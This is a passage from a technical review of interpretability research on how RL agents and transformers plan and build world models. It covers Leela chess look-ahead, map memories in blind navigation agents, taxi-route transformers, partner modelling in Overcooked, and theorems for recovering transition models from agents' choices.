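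This doesn't prove that look-ahead found the solution in every case. An earlier layer can give a high probability to the right move just because it is a capture or a check, which early layers tend to favour. More than three quarters of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures. The queen sacrifice is both a capture and a check, and it already had a probability of 46% after the first layer.

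A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the single connection in head 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead was evidently necessary for many of the dropped solutions, but nobody has shown this for most of them.

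### A late preference for safety

Leela's mistakes in these puzzles have a pattern. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they borrowed four scores from Stockfish 8, an older conventional chess program: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and the threats that each side makes. For each score c, they calculated

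Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(board after m) − c(board now)]

where π(m) is the probability that a given layer assigns to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. This is how much the score would change, on average, if Leela chose its move at that layer. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

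The researchers then changed the preference. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, they calculated which change in activity would make Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. They added this change at every square, one layer before the end, and chose its strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the change, Leela recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. In the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random changes in activity helped much less.

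Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them even if it had no hidden solutions to release. With the same change, Leela did solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that it hadn't previously solved at any layer. But another experiment supports the idea that late layers override solutions. When the researchers steered Leela towards attack near the start of the network, the correct move's probability barely changed through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain, again measured in log odds, came in the final layer, which now suppressed the move less.

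There is good evidence that a late preference for safety displaces many correct moves. How the network implements this preference is unknown. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested the cause in only one network.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than that of a pawn capture. The researchers broke the network's activity down into simpler features. When they switched off one that marks White's pawn on g2, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%.

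They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. However, removing the real pawn from the board had almost the same effect as switching off the feature, so switching it off may just have hidden the pawn from the network. When they tested the defensive reasoning more directly, the probabilities changed by only two to four percentage points. The pawn clearly matters in this position, but the explanation for this is much less secure.

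### What to check after finding a planner

A planner inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. This isn't always a fault, since most sacrifices in ordinary chess are bad and Leela's last layer makes it a much stronger player overall. But anyone who found Leela's look-ahead and assumed it chose the moves would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

The steering experiments in Sokoban have the same limitation. They show that a plan can change what an agent does, but not how often it decides the matter when nobody interferes. Several further checks would help:

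- Include the agent's failures. Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to select solved puzzles, since they needed to know which line to look for, but this selection also removed every case in which Leela dropped the solution.

- Follow the agent's preferred action through the network, layer by layer or pass by pass. If the preference changes after the plan has formed, look for whatever changed it.

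- Test situations where the plan and a simple preference favour different actions. If a quiet move is also the winning move, Leela's choice reveals nothing about which of the two decided it.

- Cut the connections that carry the plan and count how often the chosen action changes, with equally large cuts elsewhere for comparison. A drop in an action's probability may not be enough to change the choice.

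- When the agent acts badly, find out whether it had a good plan. A bad plan calls for better planning, while an overridden one may need only a change in the preference that overrode it.

- Test the whole system as people use it. With a search of up to 2,048 positions, Leela plays the correct first move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles, so a fault in the network may rarely show in the engine's play. A network that runs without a search has no such correction.

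## Finding maps of places and models of partners in an agent's memory

Sokoban and chess networks receive the whole board before every move, so they never have to remember where anything is. But a robot in an unfamiliar building sees only one room at a time, and a cook with a new partner learns how fast the partner works only by working alongside them. An agent that does well in such conditions probably keeps some record of what it can't currently see. Researchers have searched agents' memories for maps of places and models of partners.

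### Blind agents in new buildings

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained an agent that senses only its own position and heading. If it walks into a wall, it can detect this only from having moved less than it should have. The agent moves through digital copies of real houses towards a goal up to 30 metres away. It is given the goal's position relative to its starting point. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

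The network is an ordinary LSTM. Its memory is a list of 3,072 numbers with no spatial layout, unlike the DRC's grid. The reward for each step was

r = d_before − d_after − 0.001

where d is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal, and the agent earned 2.5 for stopping in the right place. Nothing in the reward asked for a map.

The blind agent reached the goal on 95.1% of trips in 18 buildings it had never entered, and a comparable agent with a depth camera reached it on 94.0%. The blind agent took longer routes, though. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by scoring each successful trip as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, and each failure as zero. The blind agent averaged 62.9% and the sighted agent 83.0%.

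The blind agent spends most of its time beside walls, but following walls can't fully explain its success. Wijmans and colleagues tested a version of the Bug algorithm, an old robotics method that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They gave it the direction to turn at each wall, an advantage the agent did not have, and its efficiency was still only 46%.

Memorized floor plans can't explain the result either, since the test buildings were new. Blind agents trained in a single building with fixed coordinates did memorize it. They took the shortest routes, didn't follow walls, and failed every trip in other buildings.

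### How far back the memory reaches

The agent has no collision sensor, but training produced something like one. A linear probe on the agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last step had ended in a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%.

An agent could remember its last collision without having a map, so Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of the past the agent needs. They rebuilt its memory at each step from only the last k observations. When k was 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

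This test puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, which could exaggerate the figure, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. These agents did better at any given limit, but even with 256 steps, the highest limit the researchers could feasibly train, they didn't match the unlimited agent.

### Transplanting the memory

A long memory could still be just a list of turns and bumps. To test whether it was more useful than that, Wijmans and colleagues copied the agent's memory at the end of a trip into a second blind agent, put it at the original starting point, and had it make the same trip. The second agent had the same design and had learned in its own training to use such memories, but had never been in the test buildings.

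The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory reached about 72%, partly because the researchers left out trips that the first agent had failed to complete. The memory itself added an estimated 13 points of efficiency and 4 points of success.

Another control tested whether any record of the journey would help. Even an LSTM with random weights retains traces of its inputs, so the researchers ran an untrained network along the trained agent's path and transplanted its memory instead. This memory helped no more than an empty one, so the useful part of the trained agent's memory was something it had learned to store.

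The transplanted memory helped just as much on the return trip, where a list of turns should help much less. The second agent also crossed ground the first had never visited, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. With its position sensor switched off, it could often complete trips of up to five metres using only the transplanted memory and its record of its own actions.

These results show that the memory contains usable information about the building. They are weaker evidence of how the first agent used that information, because the second agent learned separately to read the memory.

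### Drawing the map

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan of where an agent could walk from the agent's final memory. The plan needed to cover only the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, measured as the area both plans cover divided by the area either covers. The average overlap was 32.5% for plans drawn from the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's.

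The drawing network was far more powerful than a linear probe, and it had learned what houses usually look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, because many walls belong to corridors. The researchers accept that some of each map therefore came from the network rather than the agent's memory. But the network could also use its knowledge of houses when it drew from the untrained agent's memory, so the 20-point difference reflects what the trained agent had stored.

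The maps are incomplete. In 62% of the trips the researchers labelled by hand, the agent wandered into a dead end and came back at least once. When they trained networks to recover the agent's earlier positions from its memory, the errors were larger for positions on these excursions than for the rest of the path. The agent seems to keep what helps it reach the goal and lose much of the rest. This helps explain the shortcuts, since the second agent skipped the dead ends partly because the memory it received had already lost them.

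Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to draw maps from the memory of an agent with a depth camera. Maps drawn from the trained agent's memory overlapped with the real layout slightly less than those from an untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), but did better on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). The team suggests that a map develops only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember it. The agent might also store a sparser map, such as a list of connected rooms, which this method would miss.

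Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* that sighted agents encode which nearby places they can reach and how far they have come from the start. Masking critical individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied a maze agent that sees only the 3×3 squares around it. When they disturbed the parts of its memory that best matched the shape of its routes, its paths became twice as long and its success rate halved. The agent clearly needs these parts, but damage alone doesn't show what they represent. A more informative test would shift the agent's remembered position and check whether it sets off in the direction that would be right from there.

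### Predictions that are only as good as they need to be

A map records where things are. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, looked for something a map lacks, a transition model that predicts what follows an action. They gave an agent a second network, M, whose output could stand in for an observation, and then hid the real observations most of the time. What the agent received at each step was

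x_new = the real observation, with probability p

x_new = M(x_old, a), otherwise

where a is the agent's last action. Reward was the only training signal for both networks. Nobody scored M on whether its output resembled the real observation, so it could have produced anything that helped the agent act. The researchers did build in a place for a predictor, however, which makes this a less spontaneous case than the blind agent.

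In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it and then keep it balanced. It could do this while seeing only a tenth of the real observations. To find out what M had learned, the researchers used it as a simulator, trained new agents entirely inside it, and then moved them to the real task. The best of these agents swung the pole up but could balance it only briefly. In one simulator, the pole came to rest at a slant.

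This pattern of errors makes sense because swinging the pole up takes a series of well-timed pushes, which require good predictions between observations. Balancing is easier, and an occasional observation of the real pole is enough to correct mistakes. When the agent received observations most of the time, M didn't learn to predict at all.

The same thing happened in two other tasks. On a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical M predicted the next view accurately only when the agent moved down or right, and predicting those two directions was sufficient. In a driving game, the agent could still get round the track with 70% of the frames hidden. M predicted upcoming bends and small sideways movements of the car, but it tended not to predict forward motion on straight road.

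Some versions of M gave no readable predictions, though their agents did almost as well. In these cases, M may have acted as an extra layer of the policy, passing on signals that the agent had learned to use but that didn't resemble observations. So good performance with hidden observations doesn't prove that M has learned to predict. When M did learn to, it predicted the parts of the task where a wrong guess hurt performance.

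### Good directions from a bad map

A partial model can be enough for one task and fail badly at a slightly different one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The transformers learned to predict the next direction rather than to earn reward, but the paper's tests could also be useful for agents.

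The networks had learned the map by the usual standards. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time. One network, trained only on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its choices are legal in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

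They therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so the score is the share of cases in which the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are possible in only one of them. The researchers also forced the networks off course by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

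| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The two networks trained on efficient routes failed almost as soon as anything unexpected happened. The third network was trained on random walks, which include many odd turns and ways of recovering from them, so it had seen much more of the map in use. But even this network failed half of the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that its routes implied, the map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew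 the map those routes implied. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes didn't seem to explain the result.

### Reopening the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activity at each intersection to get a pattern for it, then used these patterns to identify the taxi's location on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they were right at least 90% of the time.

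They also showed that the network uses these patterns. In each test, the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for its real intersection and added the pattern for another one, from which a different move would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the right move for the false location. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, it chose that move in 8% of cases.

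The network also has information about streets. When the researchers added the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a direction, for 76.6% of streets the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. This is a transition model in the strict sense, although the network learned it by predicting sequences rather than from reward.

The network failed the earlier tests because it can confuse one intersection with another. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On long trips that are still far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current location gets weaker. The pattern for another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. In 94 failed compression tests that the researchers inspected, the network had the right location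 after both routes and went wrong later, during the continuation.

Strengthening the correct location signal after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with hostile detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The diagnosis is therefore at least partly right, but most of the failures on the last two tests remained. The shortest-route network, by contrast, seems to lack a good map. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections.

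How a network is trained also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks, but for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% of turns replaced, an ordinary transformer now completed 85% of its routes, and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns ahead also helps a network trained on shortest routes, though it tested detours at only 1% of turns.

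The taxi network's bad behaviour hid a good map, but a newer test of coherence suggests that a network can also have a readable map that has little to do with its behaviour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searches for sequences of legal moves that lead a game-playing network into an illegal one. It found such sequences for every network it tested, including one that had looked sound because it was trained on a large set of high-quality games. Probes could read the board from these networks, but what they read seemed to have little connection with the moves the networks produced.

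### Reading another agent's goal

Other agents are harder to map than streets because what matters about them is often invisible. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They then used a linear probe to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark each of the others would end up covering. The probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and did better on the network's first layer than on the agent's raw observations.

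The first version of this experiment was misleading because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful runs, so a probe could predict its destination without detecting anything about its intentions. The researchers removed these favourites by shuffling the agents' roles in every episode, and the figures above come from the shuffled agents.

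Even so, "intention" may be too strong a word. These agents had no memory and could see everyone's positions and the landmarks. A network that computed which landmark was nearest to each agent would probably give similar results.

The favourites also show that an agent may need to learn very little about familiar partners. Matiisen and colleagues placed each unshuffled agent with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. In one training run, the agent and its partners succeeded 78% of the time when the agent had to take its favourite landmark, but 5% of the time or less when it had to take either of the other two. The agents had divided up the landmarks during training and did not need to watch each other.

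### Cooking with strangers

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) changed an agent's partners often to make learning about them worthwhile. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. Each partner has separate speeds for preparing ingredients and serving soup, set by how many time steps it must wait between actions. For example, a partner might act every second step when preparing but only every tenth when serving.

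The learning agent is an ordinary recurrent network. It can't observe the partner's speeds directly, and neither its design nor its rewards require it to estimate them. Early in training, it received small extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. It also has an unusual extra action that sets which of the two jobs the partner does.

The researchers compared three training conditions:

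- Varied partners, with influence. The agent works with partners of many different speeds and chooses their job.
- A single partner. The agent can still choose the job, but its partner's speeds never change.
- Varied partners, without influence. The agent meets the full range of partners but can't choose their job. The researchers switched the partner's job halfway, so that the agent had a chance to observe both speeds.

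With partners whose speeds were new to it, the agent from the first condition delivered more soup than both the single-partner agent and a network without memory. It also more consistently gave partners the job they were faster at.

To find out what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues paired them with 46 partners in five kitchens. They trained linear probes to read each partner's two speeds from the agent's memory, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given moment. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the cooks worked together, as expected if the agent learns about its partner by watching.

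Accuracy rose the most for the agent with varied partners and influence, and was clearly lowest for the agent without influence. Although the agent without influence had trained with the full range of partners, its memory contained less information about their speeds than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner.

### Why influence matters

Decision theory offers a simple account of this result. Let z be the partner's speeds, a an action, and Q(a, z) the number of soups to expect. The value of knowing z is

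E_z[max_a Q(a, z)] − max_a E_z[Q(a, z)]

The first term is the average result when the agent can fit its action to each partner. The second is the best average it can get with one action for all partners. Suppose half of all partners are better at preparing and half at serving, and a team delivers ten soups when the partner has the right job and four when it has the wrong one. An agent that knows its partner delivers ten every time, while one that doesn't averages seven, so knowing the partner adds three soups on average.

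If the agent can't choose the partner's job, most of this value disappears. Some may remain, since the agent can still adjust its own work and help with whatever the partner does slowly. But training by reward then favors a record of the partner's speeds much less strongly.

The learning agent could act only at fixed intervals. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it settled on a strategy that ignored its partner. This result, too, fits the account above, since an agent that can do nearly everything alone has little use for knowing who is helping. Influence over a partner is therefore not enough to produce a partner model, which also matters for systems whose partners are human raters.

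The result for the single-partner agent is harder to explain this way. That agent had no reason to tell partners apart, but its memory still contained some information about them. Perhaps any agent that tracks the soup's progress also records how fast its partner works, even when it doesn't need to.

Comparing memories from agents that can and can't give orders also poses a problem. An agent with influence probably remembers which job it has been giving its partner, and that tends to be the job the partner is faster at. A probe could therefore decode the partner's abilities from the memory of those orders. The agent must still have responded to the partner's speed, but the difference between the conditions would look larger than it is. Wijmans and colleagues avoided a similar problem by moving their untrained network along the trained agent's path. The equivalent here would be to show each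 network the same recorded episodes and then compare the probes.

### Changing the partner midway

If the agent keeps a model of its partner, it should revise the model when the partner changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent on 600-step episodes. In half of them, the partner's speeds changed at an unpredictable moment. They then tested the agent in three kitchens with a partner that prepared quickly and served slowly for the first 300 steps, then did the reverse.

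Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens. The agent had kept the first partner mostly on preparing, and it moved the second mostly to serving. Its memory also came to resemble its memory in episodes where the partner had been fast at serving from the start. An agent that formed a fixed impression in the first few steps couldn't have adapted like this.

The agent could have adapted to its partner without planning, though. It may have learned a habit of letting the partner serve whenever it estimates that the partner is fast at serving, much like the latent-state strategy that imitates planning in the two-step task. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent predicts what would happen if it gave the partner the other job.

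### Blind cooks

In the last experiment, inspired by Wijmans and colleagues' work, the agent could sense only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding, so it couldn't see its partner. The partners now had just one job, preparing ingredients, and differed in how many of their moves were random, from none for the best to all for the worst.

Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Blind agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and a network without memory delivered 1.08. Memory and training with varied partners both help, even when the only signs of a partner's ability are its effects on the agent's own work.

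Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but the results they report for these agents all concern soup-making. A simpler explanation is that the agent might have learned to fetch ingredients itself whenever the cooking seems to have stalled. This would help with a bad partner whether or not the agent's memory contains an estimate of how bad the partner is. Probing the blind agents' memories, as the researchers did with the sighted ones, would help to settle this.

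### What is missing from the partner experiments

All of these cooking experiments use one game, in kitchens no larger than five squares by five. The partners follow fixed policies and have no goals of their own that the agent must work out. In the main experiments they differ only in two speeds, so an agent that has learned those speeds has a model of its partner in a very limited sense. A person who is slow at serving might be tired, distracted or waiting for instructions, and might also change how they work after seeing how the agent treats them.

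Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't intervene on the partner information, which is the most important gap in their evidence. They showed only that a probe can read this information and that the agent behaves as though it uses it. They suggest transplanting memory between episodes to see whether an agent adapts faster to a partner it has met before. A more direct test would be to take an agent working with a partner who serves quickly and replace only the part of its memory that encodes the partner's speeds, using the pattern for a partner who prepares ingredients quickly. If the agent then moved its partner to preparing ingredients, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, there would be the same kind of evidence for the partner model as for the routes in Sokoban.

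## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices or values

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They also gave a procedure for reconstructing the model from the agent's choices. Unlike searching inside a network for a street map or a partner's speed, this procedure doesn't require access to the network's activity or a good guess about what to look for.

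### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as input and can pursue many different goals. The simplest goals are for a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of stages is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a robot faced with a broken machine could meet its goal either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs, any of which could go wrong, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

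The agent needn't be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on any goal of up to n stages:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the true state and be deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

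Sokoban breaks one of these conditions, because a box in a corner can never get out. The Sokoban agents also had a single fixed reward rather than many goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Turning choices into probabilities

The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's goal is to press a red or a green button and then push a sticky door ten times. Each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, which then swings shut. Pressing red means the robot succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and pressing green means it succeeds if the door opens more often than that.

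| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A researcher offers the bet repeatedly, raising k from 0 one step at a time, and notes the value at which the robot switches from green to red. An optimal robot switches at 3, so the researcher estimates the probability as 3/10. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to the number of pushes times the true probability. With ten pushes the estimate can only be a multiple of a tenth, but more pushes give a finer scale.

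A less competent robot may switch at slightly the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already choose red when k is 2, because a 38% chance is just over 60% of the best available chance. The estimate would then be 0.2. It couldn't choose red when k is 1, because a 15% chance is far too low.

Because the robot has no deadline and can always get back to the door, its chance of winning depends only on the door, not on how hard the rest of the building is to cross. To recover the whole model, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and possible next state. The proof requires only that the agent be good at these bets, but each bet is a long goal. A bet with ten pushes has 21 stages, one for the button and two for each push.

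### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the largest possible error is:

| Stages, n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

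The guarantee in the first row is uninformative, because every estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. With 51 stages, the guarantee is informative even for an agent only half as successful as the best.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, the probability estimated from an optimal agent with 51-stage goals could be off by 2 percentage points, so the event might appear impossible. If an outcome is certain or impossible, the error bound is zero and the estimate is exact.

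Because the error shrinks as n grows, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a highly accurate model to achieve very long goals, even if it often fails. But few agents can keep their failure rate below a fixed limit on every long goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on its goal and the current state, its failure rate will exceed any limit below 1 once goals are long enough. For example, suppose an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at one stage. On a goal that repeats the stage 100 times, its chance of success is only about 37% of the best agent's.

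### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. They gave each agent between 500 and 10,000 random steps of experience and trained ten agents for each amount. They used simpler bets than in the proof, such as whether the agent would rather attempt several successes in a row or several failures in a row. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

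| Longest goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goals' depth beyond about 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates, since in 10,000 random steps an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about 100 times on average. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

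All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked when the average failure rate was low, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each built an explicit transition model from its experience and planned with it, although the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent designed to learn one, but not whether a model-free agent would learn one.

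### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

The bound is also useless for agents with only one-stage goals. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about such agents. The theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. It shows that even if a myopic agent always chooses optimally, its choices put no limits on any individual transition probability.

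Suppose an agent has two switches, A and B, and its goal is for a lamp to be on at the next step. It chooses A. It would make this choice if A worked 90% of the time and B 80%, if A worked 2% of the time and B 1%, or if the switches were equally good and it picked one arbitrarily. Choosing A can be optimal whatever A's chance of lighting the lamp, from 0 to 1, as long as B's chance is no higher.

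Choosing A over B shows that A is at least as good as B. A myopic agent needs to identify the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely any outcome is.

Longer goals reveal more because the agent can use one action to predict an outcome and later actions to test the prediction. It can then compare two outcomes of the same action, such as the door opening at most three times or more than three. A myopic agent has to use a single action for both the prediction and the test.

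Myopic agents may still learn a world model. The second theorem shows only that nobody could prove this from their choices, which matters for chatbots whose training rewards one reply at a time.

Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, the controller must be deterministic. The theorem is often summarized as the claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls, but they note that even a controller that always takes the same action would qualify as a "model".

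### Random choices and hidden states

Most modern reinforcement learning agents choose their actions partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. This method requires that limit because an agent that tosses a coin between red and green always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, and with an optimal agent and 51 stages, the largest possible error in estimating an even chance rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

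Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. In the original bets, the door could open in many orders, and each order counted as a separate way to succeed. Each simpler bet is a choice between just two sequences. With the 30% door, an optimal robot would rather bet on three failures in a row (34%) than on one success (30%), and on one success than on four failures in a row (24%). These two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

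More surprisingly, the theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because the bets have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and no agent can do better, so the only choice that matters is which button to press first. The outcome of the bet depends on the true state, so the agent could win without ever finding out that it had.

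The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. For example, when every state looks the same, the best choices don't depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalizing the agent for taking longer might also make the result false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states by offering the agent bets on future observations. Different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so we can't infer how the hidden states change from good bets alone. But if two histories make different observations likely, an agent that bets well on those observations has to remember which history it has had. The theorem doesn't show that the agent remembers differences that affect none of the bets.

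*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that moves between several environments and isn't told which one it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. The paper proves that if the agent does well in both buildings, its memory at the junction must differ between them.

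That difference could be as small as a single remembered fact, "left" or "right". Researchers can recover the local transition probabilities only if the agent's memory also contains enough to estimate the value of each action for a set of extra goals that test what happens next. The latent-state agent in the two-step task had only the first kind of memory.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

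The original theorem limits the agent's failure rate on its worst goal. Nayebi instead limits the average failure rate over the bets, which is much closer to how people measure performance, and also allows random choices. However, the guaranteed average error in Nayebi's version always stays above the average failure rate, whereas longer goals can make the guaranteed error in the original theorem arbitrarily small.

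This guarantee can be weak in a large environment. With 100 states, the transition probabilities average 0.01, so estimating all of them as zero would give an average error of 0.01. If the agent's average failure rate is 10%, the theorem's bound on the error is larger than that.

Nayebi also shows which questions can't be answered from the recovered model. The model predicts how often each switch would work, but it can't be used to determine whether switch B would have worked on the particular occasion when switch A failed. The transition probabilities would be the same whether one hidden cause made both switches fail together or they failed independently.

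Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time by having the agent choose between betting on exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If the agent is good at the bets for one transition, they can guarantee an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, however bad the agent is elsewhere. In an experiment with 20 states and n = 100, their guaranteed error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem.

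However, the method keeps a transition only if its true probability falls in the range that the agent's choices imply, so it requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them. Some of its accuracy comes from discarding the transitions that fail this test. It can be used to audit an agent in a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

Such an audit could still be useful. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the experiment tests the method and not model-free learning.

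### Solving for the environment

A second approach uses the agent's Q-values instead of its choices. Q-values contain more information because they say how good each action is, not just which is best. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use them to recover the transition probabilities with a method they call P-learning. It relies on a standard equation that links the value of an action to the value of the states it may lead to:

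Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

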